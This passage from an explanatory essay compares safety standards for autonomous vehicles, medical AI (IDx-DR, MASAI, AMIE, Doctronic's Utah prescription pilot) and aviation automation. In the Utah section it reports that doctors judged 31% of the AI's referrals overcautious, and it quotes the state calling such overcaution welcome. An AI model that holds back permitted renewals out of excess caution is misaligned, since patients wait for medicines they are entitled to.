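The feature test applies to one part at a time, so a better brake cannot make up for a worse mirror. This test resembles the every-measure standard, although a company has to pass it only for the rules from which it wants relief. The overall test allows such trade-offs. The U.S. Code (2018) requires a company that relies on this test to submit a detailed analysis of the whole vehicle's safety.

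NHTSA granted the first exemption for an automated vehicle without applying either test. In February 2020 it exempted a delivery vehicle made by Nuro under the low-emission condition, which requires only that the exemption not lower safety unreasonably (NHTSA, 2020). In August 2025 the agency let Zoox use public roads to demonstrate robotaxis that have no steering wheels or pedals (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi*), but Zoox could not yet charge for rides.

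The overall test came into use for these vehicles on 30 July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) exempted the Zoox car from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, windows and the protection of people inside. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

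"Overall safety" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate, because the law compares one vehicle with another and leaves out the driver. NHTSA wrote in its decision that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and that in exemption cases it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of brakes, where the agency checks whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal. This comparison doesn't cover whether the computer brakes for a child as reliably as a person would. Zoox has shown that its car is as safe as other cars without having to show that its software is as safe as a human driver.

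NHTSA has partly filled this gap with conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists the main ones. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars must not drive in bad weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Zoox must report crashes, lane departures and traffic citations, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop. These conditions limit the damage a bad driving system can do, and the reports may later allow a comparison with people. None requires Zoox to match human drivers, either on any single measure or overall.

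A company that needs no exemption avoids even these conditions. Waymo's present cars have steering wheels, so they already comply with the federal rules. Tesla has not asked for an exemption for its Cybercab, which has two seats and no driver, and expects the government to drop the rules that would block it. Cathy Chase, the president of a road safety group, told Axios that the government is pushing for mass deployment of driverless cars although "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". That is too strong for Waymo, given the IIHS results, but fair for companies that do not publish their mileage.

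NHTSA is rewriting the federal standards so that vehicles without manual controls may no longer need exemptions. It has also begun work on the first standards for how well automated cars must drive, and expects that work to take about three years. A draft House bill would go further for trucks and other commercial vehicles by requiring a documented case that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven one.

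## Medical AI under both standards

In 2018 the United States for the first time authorised an AI to make a diagnosis without a doctor. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Its maker, IDx, had to show that the system reached one minimum score for sensitivity and another for specificity, but not that it beat eye doctors on every measure, or even overall.

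### Sensitivity and specificity

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick people whom a test flags, called recall in the melanoma clinic's table. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) gives the counts for the 819 people with fully analysable results. In these counts, "disease" means either retinopathy that is more than mild or swelling near the centre of the retina.

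| | AI flags disease | AI finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| People without it | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 173 ÷ 198 = 87.4%, and specificity was 556 ÷ 621 = 89.5%. The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from statistical models. The specificity model corrects for the extra high-risk patients the researchers deliberately recruited.

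A test can always raise its sensitivity by lowering its specificity, or the reverse. If it flags everyone, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. Suppose a more cautious setting of IDx-DR found 10 of the 25 missed patients but raised 60 more false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 92% and specificity would fall to 80%, because only a better test or better photographs can raise both.

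Neither score depends directly on how common the disease is, which makes them more useful than plain accuracy. But the share of alarms that are correct does depend on it. In the trial, 173 of 238 alarms were correct, or 73%. If only 5% of patients had the disease and both scores stayed the same, about 30% of alarms would be correct.

### What American regulators ask

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A company with a low- or moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety.

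This resembles the every-measure standard with two measures, safety and effectiveness, but the new device need not be better on either. The match is loose, because the FDA can accept somewhat more risk if the benefit is larger. The baseline is another device, not a doctor. Performance can also decline over a long chain of such comparisons, as it did in the series of melanoma AIs.

The maker of a new kind of device with no existing equivalent can use a route called *De Novo*, in which the FDA decides whether the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The agency also weighs benefits against risks for the riskiest devices, which need full approval. Both routes use the reasoning of the overall standard, but the law does not require the device to do better than the people who do the work now.

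IDx-DR took the De Novo route. Later eye-screening systems could then use it as the existing device for comparison.

### How IDx-DR passed

IDx paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the AI's answers. An outside contractor held the software so that IDx could not change it during the trial.

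| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The AI had to pass on both sensitivity and specificity, so high specificity could not make up for low sensitivity. At the more cautious setting imagined above, it would have failed, because the interval around its 80% specificity would start below 77.5%. The trial is firm evidence only that true sensitivity is above the lower figure of 75%, because the interval around the estimate starts at 81.8%. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the AI exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity, but this is true only of the estimate.

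The trial did not test any doctors against these minimums. The Wisconsin readers' answers counted as correct, so the AI could at best match them. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of such cases, so the AI probably finds more retinopathy than many specialists do. But those specialists saw different patients, and the comparison leaves out their false alarms, so it cannot show whether the AI meets either standard.

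A full eye examination can also reveal other diseases. The AI did not flag six of the 11 people in the trial who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 who had possible signs of macular degeneration. IDx had not designed it to find these conditions, and the researchers estimate that only about two of the 819 people might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. Still, an AI that replaced the whole examination would probably fail the every-measure standard if detecting other eye diseases were one of the measures.

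The AI's misses look less serious when severe cases are counted separately. Of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, the AI flagged 37. A second type of scan raised the number of such people to 51, and the AI flagged 47. Most of the patients it missed therefore had moderate disease that next year's test might still catch in time. A score that counts every miss equally hides this difference, which matters when deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

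Sensitivity also depends on what the clinic does with photographs the AI cannot grade. There were 33 people with such photographs, ten of whom had the disease. Sensitivity falls to 83% if these ten count as missed and rises to 88% if the clinic sends all 33 to an eye doctor.

The FDA has authorised other autonomous systems since then, mostly for the same disease. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it cleared EyeArt in 2020, and that the maker of IDx-DR says its system is in over 1,000 clinics and accepts legal liability for its results. The agency has also cleared AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of that system with more than 1,200 patients. In 2023, the maker of IDx-DR ran a trial of a version with a cheaper handheld camera, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption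 bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Most other AI devices the FDA has authorised help a clinician and do not decide alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this service or to one supported by AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

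The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The workload figure comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

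| | With AI | Two radiologists | What the trial showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No worse, within a 20% margin |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Better |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference found |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | | Lower |

Only the interval cancers had a formal non-inferiority test. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The margin was 20%, so the AI would have failed if the upper end had reached 1.20. It would have failed with a 10% margin, even though fewer women in the AI group had interval cancers. For specificity, the researchers only tested for a difference. Failing to find one is usually weak evidence of equality, but here both groups' confidence intervals run from 98.4% to 98.6%, so any real difference must be very small.

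Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers do not fall. According to the position paper, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. That increase alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

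Gommers and colleagues also counted the more serious misses in MASAI separately. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 larger ones, compared with 48. They did not test these differences statistically, but the counts show no sign that the AI caught harmless cancers while missing more of the dangerous ones.

On these figures, AI-supported screening easily passes the overall standard and nearly passes the every-measure standard. One possible exception is the share of women called back for further tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis in which doctors called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra callbacks came at least partly from finding more cancer. A hospital that listed "women called back" as a harm would count this against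 the AI even though some of those women were ill.

The MASAI trial replaced some human readings but not the radiologists, because at least one still read every scan. A 44% saving is about what one would expect if nearly nine in ten scans went to a single reader. A hospital that wanted to remove the last reader would need a new trial, since MASAI does not show how many of the AI's mistakes that reader corrected.

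### A chatbot against family doctors

Diagnosis by conversation has many more measures. Google built AMIE, a language model that asks patients about their symptoms by text chat and suggests a diagnosis. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI (2024)*, trained actors played patients, and each consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor in random order. Specialist doctors rated the consultations on 32 qualities, and the actors rated them on 26, such as politeness and how well AMIE or the doctor explained things.

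AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. In the version Nature published in 2025, AMIE also did better than them on 30 of the 32 qualities the specialists rated and 25 of the 26 the actors rated. In the 2024 version, those figures were 28 and 24.

Under the overall standard, AMIE does better in this comparison at almost any set of weights. Whether it meets the every-measure standard depends on the three remaining qualities, on which the raters found no significant difference. That does not prove that AMIE is no worse. Someone applying this standard would have to run a non-inferiority test on each quality and explain why a small loss on one rating should outweigh better diagnoses. The qualities overlap heavily, and it is hard to argue that a loss on any one of them should be enough to rule out AMIE, as missed cancers might be.

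The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than the three qualities. Family doctors rarely diagnose strangers by typing. In a consulting room they can hear a patient's breathing, press on a painful abdomen or notice that someone looks frightened. Text chat removes these advantages and suits a system that can write long, patient answers in seconds. AMIE beat doctors who were working in an unfamiliar way. That is the right comparison for a text service but not for a clinic.

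Actors also know their symptoms from a script, while real patients forget medicines, hide embarrassing facts and have several illnesses at once. Because the actors aren't ill, the study can't show how patients fare after the consultation. A system could score well on all 58 ratings and still miss one heart attack in every thousand consultations, and a study of this size would probably not reveal it.

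*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management (2025)* tested a later version of AMIE on treatment decisions over time, including the use of laboratory results. Doctors did not do better than AMIE in any domain. Specialists who compared the treatment reasoning of AMIE and the doctors preferred AMIE's more often, but called about half of the cases a tie.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI (2026)* later tested AMIE with real patients, who chatted with it before an urgent appointment. Their doctors could read a summary. The doctors filled in 60 surveys, but in 16 cases they had not had time to look at the material. In the other 44, they rated it helpful 75% of the time. They rated it harmless 68% of the time and were neutral about harm 30% of the time, which leaves about one survey reporting harm. Doctors thought the chat had definitely or probably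 changed what they did in 57% of cases.

These answers suggest that AMIE is useful as an assistant, but they cannot show whether it could replace the appointment, because a doctor saw every patient afterwards and could correct AMIE's mistakes. "Harmless" is also only an impression, so to count severe harms, researchers would have to follow patients for weeks and record what happened to them.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

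IDx-DR only decides whether a patient should see an eye doctor, but an AI in Utah takes part in treatment. In January 2026, the state and the health technology company Doctronic began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State and federal law do not normally let software do this. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

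The AI may renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of human review:

1. a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy;
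2. the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards;
3. doctors check a random sample.

Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it now needs 250 within each group of medicines, as well as the office's permission. The change is sensible, because a good record with cholesterol pills is weak evidence that Doctronic will do well with blood thinners. But even after 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

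### What the agreement rate means

Doctronic has advertised that its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) traces that figure to a company study of urgent-care video and chat appointments, not renewals. In that study, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99% of cases, but its diagnosis agreed in only four out of five.

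The pilot's own results cover its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, shown below as counts per 1,000 requests.

| | Doctor thinks renewal is fine | Doctor wants a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passes the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |

The doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals and 69% of its referrals, or about 85% of all its decisions. If the doctors were always right, the AI referred 193 of the 258 cases that needed a closer look, a sensitivity of 75%, and renewed 655 of the 742 that did not, a specificity of 88%.

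A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate. By that count, only about 22 doubtful renewals remain per 1,000 requests, and sensitivity rises to 90%. But this procedure could only improve the AI's score, because nobody asked a second doctor about the 655 renewals that the first had approved. A second doctor might have questioned some of those. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

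Doctors called 31% of the system's referrals too cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. Patients would then wait less, but the AI would probably approve more doubtful renewals. The state isn't pressing for this change, and its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, describes overcaution in a new system as welcome.

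An agreement rate resembles the case-by-case standard Koopman expects the public to apply to robotaxis. It counts every departure from the doctor's decision as an error, so the AI can never score higher than the doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, makes a fairer comparison by reporting that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If the independent evaluation confirms this, the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, but that would not show whether patients do as well with the AI as with a doctor.

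About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors by severity, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about the kind of mistake the AI makes, but it doesn't show that the AI is safe without a doctor's review, because a doctor had to authorise every prescription. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

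### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on an outdated medicine. The state refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

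Much of this dispute is about the baseline. The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares it with ordinary practice, in which a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may also give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office concluded that requiring a full medical record for every patient would hold the AI to a higher standard than several human services.

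The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in this argument. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, but the AI has only a text conversation and a list of past prescriptions. A full record also helps most in chronic illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit. To reduce that danger, the office relies on the list of permitted medicines, which leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory checks. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, without requiring either.

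The office applies the overall standard when it weighs access against risk. It cites estimates that around 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. But delays in renewing prescriptions cause only part of that problem. Doctronic's own co-founder attributes about 30% of it to "friction" of all kinds, including cost, which faster renewals do not remove.

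Fortune quotes another objection from John Whyte of the American Medical Association, who argued that even a small error rate causes real harm at scale. That is equally true of doctors, who handle far more renewals. The useful figure would be the difference between the two error rates on the same requests, which nobody has published. A better error rate would not settle a concern raised by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford. TechTarget reports her warning about "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

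Critics have won some changes. The state has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative, from the list. The memorandum proposed asking extra questions before renewing certain blood thinners and deleting a clause in which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice. The medical board now has a working group that reviews new proposals with the office.

Doctronic was still in the first phase about seven months after the launch. According to the office, Doctronic's initial term runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision. The state has gone further with other companies. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors. It can prescribe only approved creams and similar treatments for mild cases.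 Nolla's pilot is one of three that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

The order in which Utah has proceeded makes sense under either standard. Prescribing the wrong acne cream is usually easy to reverse, so the state can learn from mistakes that do little damage. But an AI's record with acne will not show how it handles conditions in which a single error can be fatal.

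### Results for different patients

Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on IDx-DR's sensitivity, but the trial was too small to be strong evidence that there was none. It included 231 Black participants with complete results. If about a quarter of them had the disease, as in the whole group, the estimate of sensitivity for Black patients would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Only 12 participants were Asian.

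Among participants who finished the procedures, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) ended up without a fully usable result, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference, but a simple test on these counts suggests that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials. The AI was not always responsible, since the Wisconsin readers' grading was missing in more than half of all incomplete cases. Patients with cloudy lenses were also much more likely to lack a result. A clinic should still check whether the AI fails to grade some groups' photographs more often, because sensitivity and specificity leave those patients out.

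In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Dense tissue hides tumours on a mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI support raised sensitivity from 60% to 71.1% among women with extremely dense breasts. Sensitivity is still lower for these women than for others, for whom it averages about 80%. This gap does not violate the every-measure standard, which compares the AI with the radiologists in each group and does not require equal results between groups. Sensitivity improved for every type of cancer except in-situ cancer, which has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue.

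### When the alternative is no care

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. Supporters of autonomous AI argue that, for those who don't, the AI should be compared with no examination at all.

The argument can be strong even if the AI is worse than a specialist. Suppose 100 people in a district have retinopathy that needs treatment, half of them see an eye doctor every year, and the eye doctor never misses a case. The eye doctor would find 50 cases. An AI with 87% sensitivity in the family doctor's office would find 87 if all 100 took the test, and it would find more than the eye doctor if at least 58 did. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

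But the patients who already saw the eye doctor would be worse off after the change, because the AI would miss six or seven of their 50 cases. The district would do best to keep the eye doctor for them and offer the AI to everyone else. That arrangement would find about 93 cases. The comparison with no care therefore justifies using the AI for people who would otherwise go unexamined, but not closing the eye clinic.

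Under a strict every-measure standard, almost no screening test could replace the absence of screening. People who are never tested never have a false alarm, so not screening has a specificity of 100%. IDx-DR wrongly flagged 65 of 621 healthy people, so it does worse than no screening on that measure. Someone could set a generous margin for false alarms, but to choose it they would have to decide how many needless visits to an eye doctor are worth one case found. That decision trades one measure against another, so in practice it follows the overall standard.

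An AI can also leave patients worse off overall than no care would. A false "all clear" may persuade someone with blurred vision to stay at home, and finding a disease helps little if nobody nearby can treat it. A health service might also stop trying to recruit doctors once it has the AI, and patients would go without care they would otherwise have had in a few years.

The people who use the AI must really lack an alternative. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. But Doctronic renews only existing prescriptions, so each of its patients has had a prescriber, and some could have asked that person for the renewal. Under the office's recommendation, Doctronic would record why patients decline to share their medical records, and one of the listed reasons is having no previous provider. Asking every patient what they would have done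 without the AI would give a better estimate of how many had no other way to get their medicine.

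## Aircraft automation under both standards

In the Swedish breast screening trial, most mammograms had one human reader instead of two. Aircraft makers similarly plan to let one airliner pilot sleep for part of the cruise while the other flies alone with more help from automation. European regulators will allow this only if it is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Aviation has decades of experience with such comparisons, and its rules apply both standards at different levels. A manufacturer may make up for an unmet requirement with other safety features, but no gain elsewhere can make up for too high a chance of a failure that would destroy the aircraft.

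### Making up for an unmet requirement

Before a new airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks its design against hundreds of detailed requirements. Under section 21.21 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may still approve a design that fails to meet a requirement if the failure is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The European Union's certification rules contain a nearly identical clause. The same standard appears in an American fuel-tank rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), and makers of individual parts can use it under the Code's *Approval for deviation*.

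American rules called for emergency exit signs with red letters on a lit white background. Many newer airliners instead have green signs showing a running figure, which the FAA accepted as equally safe. The green signs break the rule on colour and lettering, but they serve its purpose if passengers, including those who can't read English, find the exit as easily. This is an overall standard on a very small scale, since a stronger feature can offset a weaker one only if both do the same job. Better brakes would not make up for an exit sign that passengers can't see. Even when one feature offsets another, Section 21.21 requires the FAA to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

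When a design is so new that no existing requirement fits it, the FAA writes extra requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special conditions* says these must provide safety equal to that of the existing rules. In all these cases the baseline is the existing rules, and nobody has to compare the new feature with a person, just as Zoox did not have to compare its software with a driver.

American rules for space launches allow trade-offs on some safety requirements but not others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety*, a launch company may replace a requirement with another approach if it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" equal safety. But it may not replace the main limits on public risk this way, such as the cap of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches.

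### One in a billion

Airliners have limits of this kind for each dangerous failure. Section 25.1309 of the American regulations covers catastrophic failures, meaning those that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Each one "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". Under official guidance, "extremely improbable" means about once in a billion flight hours or less often. Europe has the same limit.

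The number comes from dividing up a total. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

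1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

An aircraft can break the limit for one failure and still be much safer overall. The figures for these two designs are invented.

| Catastrophic failures per billion flight hours | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of the possible failures | 1 each | 0.1 each |
| The remaining one | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 29.9 |
| Meets the limit for every failure? | Yes | No |

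Design B would have less than a third as many disasters, but regulators would reject it. They would have good reason to, because the manufacturer knows exactly which failure to fix, and fixing it would bring the total below 11. They would also have reason to distrust the total. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours from flight time alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 750 years for a thousand aircraft that each flew 4,000 hours a year.

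Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a control system has two independent channels, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 affects both channels, for instance because they run the same faulty software, the rate rises to once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit. The result depends far more on whether the channels are really independent than on how reliable each one is.

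A strict limit on catastrophic failures gives no protection against a failure that the manufacturer has classified as less severe, and that classification can depend on how engineers expect pilots to respond. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could make a flight-control function called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not classified this failure as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, the crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

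### A safety system that can cause collisions

Regulators judge collision-avoidance systems by their total effect, even though these systems occasionally cause the accident they are meant to prevent. TCAS II, the system on today's airliners, tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When another aircraft gets dangerously close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

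Engineers measure the benefit with a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (collisions left unresolved + collisions newly caused) ÷ collisions expected without the system.

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a lower ratio means fewer collisions. In an invented example, two systems each face 100 encounters that would end in a collision without the system, and many others that would end safely.

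| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions left unresolved | 15 | 5 |
| Collisions newly caused | 3 | 13 |
| Risk ratio | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The two systems are equal under the overall standard. Someone who counts newly caused collisions as a separate measure would prefer System A, but both systems would then fail the every-measure standard, because flying without either one causes no such collisions. Both systems shift risk from some encounters to others, but they lower every passenger's risk as judged before the flight, so this trade is easier to justify than one between car users and pedestrians.

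The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, sets maximum risk ratios for the logic of such systems, which developers test in simulated encounters:

- 0.18 if the other aircraft does not have the system;
- 0.04 if both aircraft have it and both crews obey;
- 0.32 if both have it but the other crew does not respond.

An aircraft with the system can be a greater danger than one without it, because once the two units have coordinated a climb for one aircraft and a descent for the other, each crew relies on the other to follow its instruction.

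ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, has exchange rates built into its design. Its developers assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and much smaller ones to alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then calculated which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each of millions of situations. If the developers raise the penalty for an alert, pilots get fewer needless alarms but the system prevents fewer collisions. The hospital faces the same kind of trade-off when it changes its AI's operating point. In the developers' simulations, ACAS X had a lower collision risk and fewer alerts than TCAS II, so the choice between the two does not depend on the exact exchange rate.

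### Überlingen

Mixed obedience contributed to a collision on 1 July 2002, after a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice his employer tolerated. Maintenance work had also disabled the main telephone line and part of his warning system. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend.

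Moments later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo pilots followed TCAS, but the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

If the cargo jet had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Russian airliner would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it. This would therefore count in a risk ratio as a collision that TCAS helped to cause, although it would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if both had ignored TCAS and followed the controller. The German investigators also blamed the international rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whom pilots should obey.

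Under Koopman's case-by-case standard, the Überlingen collision would count heavily against TCAS, because the controller's late instruction might have prevented it if TCAS had not been there. Regulators kept the system because it prevents far more collisions than it causes. ICAO clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, and engineers improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft doesn't follow its own.

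In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt. The near miss was a warning, but Japanese investigators published their report only after the Überlingen collision, so collecting reports of near misses was not enough to prevent that collision.

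### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which a crew of two would take turns resting during the cruise and would both be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. A later step, *single-pilot operations*, would put only one pilot on board.

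Travel Tomorrow, a travel news site, reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the first step. Airbus argues that pilots could better organise their time in the cockpit. According to AviTrader, an aviation trade publication, the industry is also responding to a shortage of pilots.

EASA hired researchers led by the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether the first step could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), they examined what the second pilot contributes in 25 situations, such as a fuel leak, a fire or a sick passenger. They used earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiments covered sleepiness and boredom in an Airbus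 A320 simulator, and normal flying and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, or regular visits by cabin crew | In an older study, colleagues noticed a subtle problem after 90 seconds on average. No single instrument can detect every kind |
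| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Software, or the pilot checking their own work | Software can check some predictable tasks. One pilot who was alone chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing |
| Helps in an emergency | Automation, then the resting pilot | Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |
| Takes over during toilet breaks | None | Healthy pilots go about every two hours, and a solo period could last two and a half |

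Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone rated their normal workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. But in that test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be much harder to handle, because at 35,000 feet a person has only 15 to 30 seconds before becoming too confused to put on an oxygen mask.

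The researchers put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, it is a thousand times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic system failure. That limit does not apply to pilots, but it gives an idea of how good the automation would have to be. To meet it, the aircraft would have to keep itself safe in 999 of every 1,000 incapacitations until the resting pilot took over, or land itself if there were only one pilot on board.

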